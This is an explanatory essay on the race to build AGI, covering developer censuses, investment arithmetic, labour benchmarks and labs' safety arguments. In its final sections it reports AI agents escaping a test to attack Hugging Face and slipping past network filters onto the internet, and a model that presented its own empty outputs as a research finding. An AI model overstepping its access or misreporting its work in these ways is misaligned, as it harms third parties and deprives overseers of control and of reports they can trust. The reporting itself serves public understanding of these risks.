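# The race to build artificial general intelligence: why human-level AI as a commodity attracts large, small and secretive developers

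## What the developers are racing to build, and who they are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI), also called human-level AI, is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all mental tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not an AGI, because it can only play chess. An AGI could learn chess, draft a contract, find the fault in a power station and design a better AGI. The last of these abilities worries people most, because once AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems (recursive self-improvement), they may soon produce superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all mental tasks.

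Large companies, teams of a few dozen people and secretive projects are trying to build AGI, although many of those involved think it could kill everyone. Some want the money, and others think the world is safer if a careful developer gets there before a careless one.

John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1956 for machines with the whole range of human intelligence, but by about 2000 people were using it for chess programs and spam filters. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), researchers planning a book in 2001 wanted a name for the original ambition, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded the laboratory DeepMind, proposed "artificial general intelligence". Some years later they learned that the physicist Mark Gubrud had used the phrase in 1997, in an article on automated arms production.

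Developers now define AGI in ways that fit their own work. OpenAI's 2018 charter describes it as highly autonomous systems that outdo people at most economically valuable work. Wu Jiangfeng (2026) notes in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that this definition leaves out consciousness and humanlike thinking. DeepMind grades systems on five levels of performance and breadth. Anthropic prefers the term "powerful AI" and ties the idea to risk. In September 2026, after the release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spoke of the start of the AGI era, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. Neither man named a definition or a test, as the AGI Society points out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026). Astra's benchmark scores do not settle whether they were right. On ARC-AGI-3, which drops a system into unfamiliar environments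 without instructions, the model scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. On AutomationBench, which is closer to routine office work, Wu gives its score as 41.4%. The office score is probably more relevant to anyone who wants to sell mental work, and it suggests that in September Astra still fell short of OpenAI's own economic definition.

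### Two meanings of "commodity"

That economic definition is the one that explains the race, because it treats AGI as something to sell. But human-level AI could be a commodity in two senses, with opposite consequences for the seller.

In one sense, human-level AI as a commodity means human-level mental work sold by the unit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described intelligence at a BlackRock event in Washington as "a utility, like electricity or water", which people would buy "on a meter" (*Sam Altman says OpenAI wants to sell intelligence like a utility*). This could work because a trained model is a file. Whoever holds the file can run one copy or a hundred thousand, given enough computers, and every copy has the skill of the original. A firm could add a copy by renting another machine, whereas to add a human engineer it must hire one away from another employer or wait for a student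 to finish training. The supply of skilled mental work would then depend on chips and electricity, and the seller's market would include most of the mental work that employers now pay people to do.

Economists use "commodity" in the other sense, to mean a product that is interchangeable between sellers. One seller's copper is as good as another's, so buyers choose on price, sellers undercut one another, and the price falls towards the cost of producing one more unit. Commoditisation is the process by which rival products become interchangeable. AI already shows signs of it. *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a piece on the website of the safety organisation FAR.AI, reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek matched American models only months old at a tenth of the cost.

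A simple calculation shows how much the two senses can differ. A seller's profit is the number of units sold multiplied by the margin on each, which is the price less the cost. Suppose a developer sells a billion hours of human-level work a year at one dollar above cost, earning a billion dollars. If a rival then offers work of the same quality and the margin drops to one cent, the developer earns only ten million dollars on the same number of hours, though its customers are better off. Electricity is similar in that whole economies run on it, yet hardly anyone pays extra for one power station's kilowatt-hours over another's, so Altman's comparison is less reassuring for his investors than it sounds. Human-level AI could be worth a great deal to the world but earn the company that builds it little, unless that company can stay ahead of its competitors.

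### Barrat's account of 2013

In *Our Final Invention* (2013), the documentary filmmaker James Barrat introduced general readers to the question of who was building human-level AI, and why. He thought that whoever built it first would stay ahead, and wrote that corporations and government agencies were spending billions on it. He named Cycorp, Google, Novamente, Numenta, Self-Aware Systems, Vicarious Systems and DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. A contemporary review, Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2013), sorts the developers by how much outsiders could see of their work. Some academic and commercial groups worked fairly openly and published their results. Others were "stealth companies" or hidden divisions of well-known ones, and still others had government money or worked inside secret programmes. The reviewer thought they all feared that an adversary would get AGI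 first and could use it against them, so each would press on despite any worries about losing control.

Barrat bases this first-mover advantage on the speed of self-improvement. The book opens with an imaginary AI that rewrites its own program every few minutes and becomes 3% more intelligent each time. Because these gains compound, the machine is a thousand times as intelligent after about 234 rewrites. Barrat has it go from human level to that point in two days, or roughly twelve minutes per rewrite. A rival who began the same process two days later would stay a factor of a thousand behind for as long as the process lasted. This conclusion follows from the numbers, but they come from a fictional scenario. If each rewrite gained less than the one before, because the easy improvements came first, the rival would close the gap and coming first would be worth less.

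The statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Alan Turing on breaking German codes, introduced the idea of an "intelligence explosion" in a 1965 paper. It opened by saying that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from the book, Barrat describes a biographical note that Good wrote in 1998 but never read out. In it, Good suspected that "survival" should read "extinction", and he said that international competition made it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

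Barrat had much less evidence about the secret part of the field. Allison Berke, who reviewed his book alongside work by two other authors in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* for the US Air Force's university press, observed that he drew "sinister conclusions" from the secrecy of companies like Google and from DARPA's funding aims. Companies may keep quiet for many commercial reasons, so their secrecy is poor evidence of what they are doing. Seth Baum, a researcher on global catastrophes, was friendlier to the book in his Scientific American review, *Our Final Invention: Is AI the Defining Issue for Humanity?*, and agreed that economic and military pressures were pushing AI forward. But he was not sure that AI would be as transformative as Barrat expected, and he noted that AGI was then a small branch of AI research that most AI researchers did not worry about. Two years later, Ben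 Goertzel, whose company Novamente was on Barrat's list, wrote that people who heard what he did for a living used to tell him he was nuts, but were now as likely to ask whether Google had already done it (Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*).

### The censuses of 2017 and 2020

Baum went on to count AGI projects at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), which he directs. The institute published a first census in 2017 and a second, *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020), three years later. Both use only openly published information. For the second, the researchers searched the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, the web, the company database Crunchbase and the code-sharing site GitHub, and followed up suggestions from readers. They included a project if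 it had been visibly active in the past three years and either described itself as an AGI project or was trying to build something that others would regard as AGI. They classified each project by a fixed set of attributes.

Fitzgerald and colleagues found 72 active projects in 37 countries, up from 45 in 30 countries in the first census. The increase is mostly due to better searching. When they applied the new methods to 2017, they found that at least 70 projects had been active then. Their figures for 2020 follow. The rows for institution type and goal each add up to more than 72 because a project could have more than one of either.

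| Attribute | Number of projects |
|---|---|
| Institution | private company 39; university 15; listed company 6; nonprofit 6; government 3; none 7 |
| Full-time staff (approximate) | up to 5: 30; 5 to 15: 23; 15 to 30: 13; 30 to 50: 2; 50 or more: 4 |
| Stated goal | benefit to humanity 38; knowledge 26; transhumanist aims 5; profit 3; natural ecosystems 3; animal welfare 3; unspecified 18 |
| Military ties | identified 9; ruled out 2; undetermined 61 |
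| Attention to safety | active 18; moderate 12; dismissive 4; unspecified 38 |

The four largest projects were OpenAI, DeepMind and two academic brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, the Human Brain Project and Blue Brain. The largest had more than a hundred times the staff of the smallest, some of which seem to have been one person's hobby. Most of the nine military connections were funding for basic research, and the researchers saw no sign of a government pursuing AGI for strategic advantage. Many projects shared staff, parent organisations or research. The researchers took this as evidence that the community was at least partly working together, so the field did not look much like Barrat's race.

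Fitzgerald and colleagues recorded a goal only where a project had stated it, so they counted only three of the 45 projects at for-profit companies as seeking a profit. They warned that some projects might be recklessly pursuing their own interests while presenting themselves as responsible. Others may work on safety without mentioning it. The second census found six projects that had been active in 2017 but were not publicly visible at the time. The researchers inferred that about six more might be hidden in 2020, and they treated their count of 72 as a lower bound. This estimate relies on projects that eventually became public, so it can't account for military programmes that stay secret, which the researchers put outside the scope of their study.

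The researchers' most consequential choice was to leave out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large neural networks, unless those projects said they were aiming at AGI. There were too many to examine individually, and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI. The researchers acknowledged that if it could, the landscape would look substantially different.

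The censuses are best read as a record of the field just before large investments arrived, and the field looks different now. Deep learning produced GPT-6 Astra and the other frontier models, meaning the most capable systems of the day, and the two Lausanne projects are no longer the benchmark for size. Businesses with no AGI project of their own have also adopted the vocabulary. The investment site The Motley Fool counted 29 companies that have used the language of AGI in US securities filings since 2023, according to WPXI's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026). New companies are raising large sums on the promise of recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) names Recursive Superintelligence, which has raised hundreds of millions of dollars, and Discovery Loop, which has Google's backing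 and plans to set its automated research system to work on its own architecture first. Government interest has grown too. GCRI found no strategic interest in 2020, but *DoD & AGI Preparedness* takes a contest between the United States and China for granted, and argues that it would be disastrous to confuse that contest with the race to AGI itself.

### Three kinds of developer and three measures

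Barrat's groups and GCRI's categories are still mostly enough to sort today's developers. A large corporate laboratory employs hundreds or thousands of people and can pay for the computing power ("compute") needed to train and run frontier AI systems. Its money comes from a parent company, customers or outside investors. A small team has at most a few dozen people. By that standard, 66 of the 72 projects in the 2020 census were small teams, and even the "large" ones, with fifty or more staff, might look modest now.

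A secretive project conceals what it is building, or that it is building anything. It may be a stealth company, which is a private firm that keeps its work and sometimes its existence from the public. It may also be a covert programme, which its sponsor, usually a state, conceals or denies. Keeping some methods secret, as every commercial laboratory does, does not make a project secretive if outsiders know that it exists, roughly what it aims to build and what its products can do.

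A developer can be both small and secretive. Sanctuary AI, a Canadian company, was an example in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues put its staff at 15 to 30 and noted that it was in "stealth mode", though it had a website. Goertzel, criticising the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, attributes to him the view that it may well be best for safety if a small elite group develops advanced AI in secret.

Resources and credibility help in comparing these developers. Resources are the money, compute and skilled people available to a developer. GCRI used staff numbers as a rough stand-in for the ability to build AGI, but warned that they could mislead because a small, underfunded group might get lucky. Credibility is the reason outsiders have to believe that a developer can do what it says, based on its published results, working products and the record of the people involved. A claim alone is weak evidence.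 Besides its 72 projects, the 2020 census lists 39 others that announced a focus on AGI but showed little or no work on it. Some may have used the term because it drew attention.

Investor appeal is how willing investors are to pay for a share in the outcome. It overlaps with credibility, but investors consider the size of the payoff and the share they could keep as well as the odds of success. A project with a small chance of capturing a market as large as all mental work may therefore appeal to them far more than a respected university project with nothing to sell. The measure applies only loosely to a covert state programme, because the state funds it and may want a military return.

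## The case that the prize justifies entering, even at long odds

### What AI labour could earn

The financial argument for building AGI starts from what the world pays for work. The International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for employment, estimates the share of economic output that goes to workers. According to Our World in Data's *Labor share of gross domestic product (GDP)* (2026), the ILO counts wages, benefits in kind, employers' social contributions and the part of self-employed people's income that rewards their own work. This broad measure is useful to a seller of AI labour because an employer who replaces a worker saves the contributions as well as the wage. The ILO's figure is a percentage, so converting it to dollars requires assumptions. If the world produces $100 trillion a year and workers receive half of it, using round numbers rather than official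 ones, the world's pay is $50 trillion a year.

A seller's revenue is that total multiplied by the share of the work that AI does and the fraction of the wage that the seller charges. If AI did a tenth of the world's work at a fifth of the wage, revenue would be $1 trillion a year. Customers would have reason to buy because they would save $4 trillion on work that used to cost them $5 trillion.

To compare this income with the cost of entering the race, an investor has to convert it into a single sum. Suppose compute and other costs take half the revenue, leaving a profit of $500 billion a year. If that profit lasted forever, an investor content with a 5% return would pay $10 trillion for it, since 5% of $10 trillion is $500 billion. An investor who wanted 10%, as people usually do from a risky business, would pay $5 trillion.

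The estimate could be far too high or far too low. Much of the world's pay is for physical work, which AI can't do without robots. Wages would also probably fall wherever AI competed with people, so a fifth of the wage would be worth less. But people buy more of a thing when it gets cheaper. A corner shop that would never hire a market analyst might pay a few dollars for the analysis. The financial argument can hold even if the estimate is several times too high, because entering the race costs so much less than the prize is worth.

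Workers' share of output was already falling without AGI. According to UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024), labour income grew by 53% over the period the ILO examined, five percentage points less than productivity. The ILO warned that generative AI could push pay down further unless governments intervened. Output that doesn't go to workers goes mostly to the owners of capital, and investors in AGI hope to own the capital that replaces workers.

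### When entry pays

The numbers from here to the end of the discussion of investors are invented, and chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

A team that spends $1 billion for a 1-in-1,000 chance at a $10 trillion prize has expected winnings (the prize multiplied by the chance of winning it) of $10 billion, ten times what it spends. The team will almost certainly lose that money, but by this measure it should enter at any odds better than 1 in 10,000.

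The weak point of this argument is the invented 1 in 1,000 chance of winning. There are no past AGI races from which to estimate a team's chances, and an honest founder could be off by a factor of a hundred. At odds of 1 in 100,000, the expected winnings are $100 million, a tenth of the stake. A crude estimate treats the race as a lottery in which each dollar buys one ticket. Against five rivals spending $200 billion each, a team with $1 billion would hold one ticket in 1,001, so the invented figure is not absurd. But it would be far too generous if building AGI had a minimum cost that the team could not afford.

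For large developers, the number of rivals matters more. If n entrants each spend c for an equal chance at a prize worth V, each has expected winnings of V/n, so entry pays as long as n is less than V/c. With a prize of $10 trillion and a cost of $200 billion each, entry pays as long as there are fewer than 50 entrants.

| Entrants | Expected winnings of each | Expected profit of each | Expected profit of all together |
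|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2 trillion | $1.8 trillion | $9 trillion |
| 10 | $1 trillion | $800 billion | $8 trillion |
| 25 | $400 billion | $200 billion | $5 trillion |
| 50 | $200 billion | nothing | nothing |
| 60 | $167 billion | a loss of $33 billion | a loss of $2 trillion |

The last column falls with every new entrant because total spending rises while the prize stays the same. An eleventh developer, for example, would expect a profit of about $709 billion, but the first ten together would expect about $909 billion less than before. The difference is the $200 billion that the newcomer spends. Entry can therefore be a good decision for each developer and a waste for the group, even before considering safety.

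This assumes that the winner keeps the whole prize. If competition between sellers left only a tenth of it, $1 trillion, entry would be worthwhile for at most five developers, and the small team would expect to win $1 billion on average, exactly what it spends. This also assumes that someone wins. If there is an even chance that nobody builds AGI before the money runs out, the limit of 50 developers drops to 25, and the limit of five drops to two.

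### The all-pay auction

The race to AGI resembles an all-pay auction, in which every bidder pays what it bid but only the highest bidder gets anything. A developer that reaches AGI too late can't recover what it spent on salaries, electricity and failed training runs.

If two bidders both value the prize at $1 trillion, neither can safely settle on one bid. If the first were certain to bid $400 billion, the second would bid slightly more, and the first would then do better by bidding nothing or by going higher. The economists' solution is for each to pick a bid at random, with every amount from zero to $1 trillion equally likely. A bid of $300 billion then wins three times in ten, so its expected winnings are $300 billion, exactly its cost. The same holds for any other bid, so neither bidder can gain by changing its method. On average, each bids half the prize and together they spend all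 of it, like the 50 entrants in the table.

Developers spend in rounds and can see roughly what their rivals are spending, which makes it harder to drop out than if each submitted a single sealed bid. In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a similar game, the dollar auction, in which the highest bidder wins a dollar but the second-highest bidder also has to pay. A player who has bid 90 cents and is outbid at 95 loses 90 cents by stopping, but could still break even by bidding a dollar. The rival then faces a similar choice, and the bidding can easily go past a dollar.

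The same reasoning works with larger sums. Suppose two developers have each spent $1.2 trillion pursuing a $1 trillion prize, and another $100 billion would give either of them an even chance of winning. Both would have been better off staying out. But each now compares a further $100 billion with expected winnings of $500 billion, and keeps spending. They correctly ignore the money already spent, so the size of their losses doesn't stop them. This differs from the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people spend more because they have already spent a lot. Past spending also gives the developers trained staff and working data centres, which make the next round less expensive for them than for a newcomer.

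Unlike a losing bidder in Shubik's game, a developer that quits can recover some of its spending by selling its chips and buildings, and one that finishes second may still have products that customers pay for. These differences make quitting less painful and entering less daunting.

### Why investors accept likely failure

An investor who buys a tenth of the small team for $100 million has 999 chances in 1,000 of losing the money. In the remaining case, the stake is worth $1 trillion. Few people would put their savings into such a bet, but a fund that makes many investments can treat a total loss as routine. It could also back several competing developers, which would raise its chance of owning part of the winner but mean paying for the losers too.

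The $100 million is also the most that the investor can lose. Limited liability means that shareholders don't owe the company's debts or court-awarded damages beyond what they paid for their shares. If the company causes more harm than it can pay for, it goes bankrupt and its victims bear the rest.

Suppose the small team's project adds a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that costs the world $1,000 trillion. The expected harm is $100 billion, more than ten times the $9 billion that the team and its investors expect to gain after costs. Someone who counted everyone's losses would stop the project. The investors, however, lose at most $1 billion whether the project causes a disaster or simply fails, so the risk of disaster hardly changes their calculation.

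Limited liability would not protect investors from dying with everyone else in an extinction. But an investor who weighs only personal losses ignores nearly all of the harm, which would fall on some eight billion other people. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the economist Li Gan models a similar problem among developers, in which each laboratory gains by arriving earlier but bears only part of the danger that its speed adds. Even when the laboratories in the model coordinate, they maximise only their joint payoff, which excludes the public's losses.

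Regulation or compulsory insurance could make developers pay for more of the risk in advance. Without them, a project can appeal to investors even if its risks to the world outweigh its benefits.

### How close AI is to selling as labour

The estimate of $1 trillion a year depends on AI doing whole pieces of paid work to a standard that customers accept. The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can do this, using real freelance projects. Researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and the data company Scale AI built it mainly by buying past work from professionals on the marketplace Upwork. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes 240 projects in 23 categories, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633. A few large projects raise these averages, and the median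 project took 11.5 hours and cost $200.

Each project consists of the client's brief, the files needed for the job and the work a professional delivered. An AI agent receives the brief and the files and has to complete the job. Three people then compare its work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the human's.

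In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or about six projects. It would have earned $1,720 of a possible $143,991. That is 1.2%, lower than its automation rate because the jobs it completed paid less than average. Some failures were elementary, such as corrupted files and, in one case, an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes.

By July 2026 the best rate was 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The best rate reached 41.3% in November, when Anthropic released *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Two other strong models, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, stood at about 21%. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that Fable 5.2 barely improved on Opus 5.5 in some other tests, but thought this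 result alone showed it could do work that had been impossible before.

Better models only partly explain the rise up to July. For that round of tests, the Center for AI Safety gave the agents a desktop with more than 30 professional applications, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised the work until it accepted the result or the budget ran out. A company selling AI labour could do the same, so the improvement is still relevant to investors. The testers also found that success did not become rarer as projects got longer. The models took minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but they still could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional can do quickly. Companies selling AI labour therefore have no reason to expect that AI will take only small jobs.

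Price is a separate problem. The testers allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project, three-quarters of the median cost when a person did the work. If every attempt had used the full allowance, each acceptable project would have cost about $950 including failures, more than the average freelancer's fee. That figure is a ceiling, because many attempts cost less than the limit. With the same allowance and an automation rate of 41.3%, the ceiling would be about $360. This is a large improvement in a few months, but it is still above the median fee and excludes the cost of having someone check the work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) observes that many tasks already cannot justify the price of Fable 5.2. For much of the market, it is therefore still an assumption that work can be sold at a fifth of the wage.

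The index also omits much of what employers pay for. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, jobs that involve talking to the client, such as tutoring, and jobs done in a team, such as project management. They also left out work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some work that their evaluators could not easily inspect, including back-end programming. An agent that completed every project in the index might still do worse than people at all of these. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) calls the model "almost" AGI for intellectual tasks on a computer, but adds that in most jobs using a computer is just one task among many.

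Results from inside a workplace are less encouraging for a seller. The research organisation Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's tasks, such as designing graphics and planning research, and marked them against the standards it applies to employees. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October 2026 the two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one pilot experiment, Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of the runs returned nothing, then presented the missing answers as a finding about the models it was studying. An employer would have to reject or revise work like that. Hong (2026) tested six newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none of them met the standard for employees either.

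### The objection from slow adoption

Even a model that passed such tests might not bring in revenue quickly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks whose results people can verify and on open-ended ones. They accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving fast, but argue that human and organisational change, more than capability, will set the pace of its effects. A hospital that bought AI diagnosis would have to connect it to patients' records, retrain its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes, and a more capable model would do little to speed up that work.

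Hong and colleagues have a different explanation for AI's modest economic effects so far. Work that meets 65% of the requirements still needs a person to find and fix the mistakes, so it saves little. Once a model meets the full standard on a task, they expect people to hand the task over. They saw this with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If they are right, adoption could be slow for years and then sudden. But Epoch is a small organisation that studies AI, and a hospital or a tax office would probably take longer to change a routine. Freelance work lies somewhere in between, since a client who already buys finished projects from strangers has little to reorganise.

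An investor can also reply that the prize may justify entry even if it arrives late. At a 5% return, a ten-year wait reduces the value of the $10 trillion prize to about $6.1 trillion, enough to cover 30 developers spending $200 billion each instead of 50. At a 10% return, the prize is worth $5 trillion without a delay and about $1.9 trillion with a ten-year wait, enough to cover nine. The small team with a 1-in-1,000 chance would still have an expected payoff of about $1.9 billion for the $1 billion it spends. Early investors may not have to wait ten years, because they can sell their shares to others who expect the payoff.

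This reply works if the wait is the only thing that changes. Chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years, so a developer that must stay at the frontier for a decade before its customers are ready would have to keep buying new ones after the initial $200 billion. Its rivals would also have those ten years to catch up. A three-year lead is worth a great deal if customers adopt AI in two years, but very little if they take ten. For investors, then, the more serious danger in slow adoption is that several companies will be selling the same thing by the time customers are ready to buy.

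## The case that careful developers must be at the front

Money is only part of the reason developers are racing to build AGI. Many people who build AI think it poses an existential risk, meaning it could cause human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's control over its future. The founders of several leading laboratories saw this danger as a reason to build AGI themselves. They reasoned that if somebody is going to build it regardless, someone who takes the danger seriously should get there first, set the standards for other developers and have a say in the laws.

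### From DeepMind to Anthropic

Shane Legg told an interviewer in 2011, the year after he co-founded DeepMind, that AI was his number one risk for this century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the lab's founders reportedly made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Even so, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk in May 2015 that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman, Musk and several others launched OpenAI that December, and the email later came out in Musk's lawsuit against it. According to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), OpenAI's founders feared that AGI could slip out of human control, and they trusted a nonprofit to build it more than they trusted a profit-seeking company like Google, which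 then had the leading laboratory.

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter that it had to build cutting-edge AI because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". It also promised that if another careful project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it. Brockman expressed a similar priority when he said "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it", a remark quoted in *An Open Letter*, Not For Private Gain's appeal to keep OpenAI under nonprofit control.

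Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, left with several colleagues and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he thought developers could change the probability of an AI disaster. He also thought one company could make its competitors' models safer as well as its own by showing that careful practices were compatible with commercial success. He calls this the "Race to the Top". Rivals could copy the safety methods that Anthropic published, and would have to match its standards to hire good people. Amodei asks recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to mention it to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

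Musk, by then a critic of OpenAI, founded xAI in 2023, the same year he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024. But people who distrust a lab do not have to start a rival. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, left OpenAI in 2021 and founded a research nonprofit. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic because he thought it and OpenAI were racing to build systems that people might not be able to control, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*.

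### What the argument requires

The case for entering rests on four claims: somebody will build AGI anyway, the careful firm really is more careful, its entry does not speed up the others much, and it can use a lead to work on safety. Illustrative odds help show how much each claim matters. In a comment on StanislavKrym's LessWrong forum post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Roger Dearnaley imagines a developer who thinks AI has about an 80% chance of going right if its own firm builds it quickly, and about 60% if anyone else in the race does.

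If that firm stays out and a rival builds AGI, the chance of a good outcome is 60%. If it enters and has a one-in-three chance of coming first, the figure rises to about 67%. But if the firm overrates itself and is only five points better than its rivals, entering adds less than two points. Even if it judges itself correctly, its entry could make everyone hurry. If that lowered every developer's chance of a good outcome by ten points, the overall chance would fall to about 57%, which is lower than if the firm had stayed out.

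The Race to the Top could help even if Anthropic never won. If Anthropic's example made every rival five percentage points more likely to produce a good outcome, the chance of a good outcome with a rival in first place would rise from 60% to 65%.

### Whether somebody would build it anyway

Altman, Brockman and Sutskever defended this claim in the 2023 OpenAI essay *Governance of superintelligence*. They argued that the cost of building superintelligence was falling every year while the number of developers grew, and that stopping its development would take something like a global surveillance regime.

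If any single frontier company, such as Anthropic, closed tomorrow, its competitors would probably reach the same capabilities soon afterwards. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei puts the gap between US frontier companies at a few months at most, and their lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, with rare exceptions.

But the claim may hold for each company separately without holding for all of them together. If every frontier developer stopped, the next group might need years to catch up, or governments might use the time to keep them from trying. The claim was also weaker in 2015, when Google had a clear lead and there were fewer people to stop. OpenAI and Anthropic have since helped make it true by training staff, attracting investors and demonstrating what was possible.

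### Whether the careful firm is more careful

OpenAI's history suggests that a firm founded on caution may not stay cautious. Jan Leike, who had co-led its work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* forbids the company from deploying a model above a certain level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) reports that when the company revised the framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to "adjust" its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections. This could reverse the Race to the Top, with one careless company lowering everyone's standards. Fortune (2025) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who accused the company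 of "quietly reducing its safety commitments" by dropping a requirement to test fine-tuned models, though he was happy overall that it had updated the framework.

Anthropic has kept closer to its founding purpose, but it is hard to say how much safer that makes it. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a closed test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to get material to help them complete the test. Anthropic maintained that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A month later, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. Of the autonomous hacks that AI companies had recently disclosed, only OpenAI's involved a model breaking out onto the internet,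 according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). In the others, including those at Anthropic and Meta, the developer had given the model internet access, on purpose or by mistake.

Coxon said of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly". Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), posted in his support. Hubinger believes Anthropic is trying its best, but he wrote that it does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Even if Anthropic is the most careful developer, the 80% in Dearnaley's example could be far too optimistic.

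### Whether its entry speeds up the rest

Amodei concedes much of this point. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise the others' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". OpenAI's founders wanted an alternative to Google. When their company released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's managers were so alarmed that they declared a "code red" and rushed out a competing chatbot. Google may well have built one eventually, but OpenAI's release made it do so sooner.

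Some evidence supports the Race to the Top, however. In September 2026 Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, outsiders who have roughly the same access as an employee and check whether a company keeps its safety promises. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence then recommended similar steps for the whole industry. In October two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system. These events fit Amodei's account, although by then OpenAI had its own reasons to want outside testing.

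The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he argues that Anthropic's racing pushes others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best practices are still "woefully inadequate". If he is right about the practices, bringing every rival up to Anthropic's level would not make up for the time lost to racing.

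Amodei also wants to work at the frontier because safety research needs capable models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, and compares studying the alignment of that year's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use them to study how such behaviour arises and how to prevent it. This is a good reason to want access to frontier models but a weaker reason to build them, since METR and Redwood found OpenAI's vulnerabilities without being frontier developers.

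### What the pauses of 2026 bought

A lead is useful for safety only if the leader is willing to give some of it up. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which developers reward a model for successful attempts at a task, for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and preliminary evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be capable of critically dangerous hacking as reasons for slowing down. The company used the time to secure its research systems and extend its monitoring, which it estimated would need about a fifth as much compute as the activity being monitored. It reported "great cost and delays" to its research and kept its largest planned run of reinforcement learning on hold, but still released Astra within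 weeks.

OpenAI's second pause followed another failure, on 20 September, when an agent that was supposed to search an offline copy of the web found a gap in the company's network filters and reached a public chatbot service. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company admitted that its safety case had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. It stopped the run, and then all other training and evaluation of its most capable models. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the company resumed on 1 October, with no internet access for frontier training.

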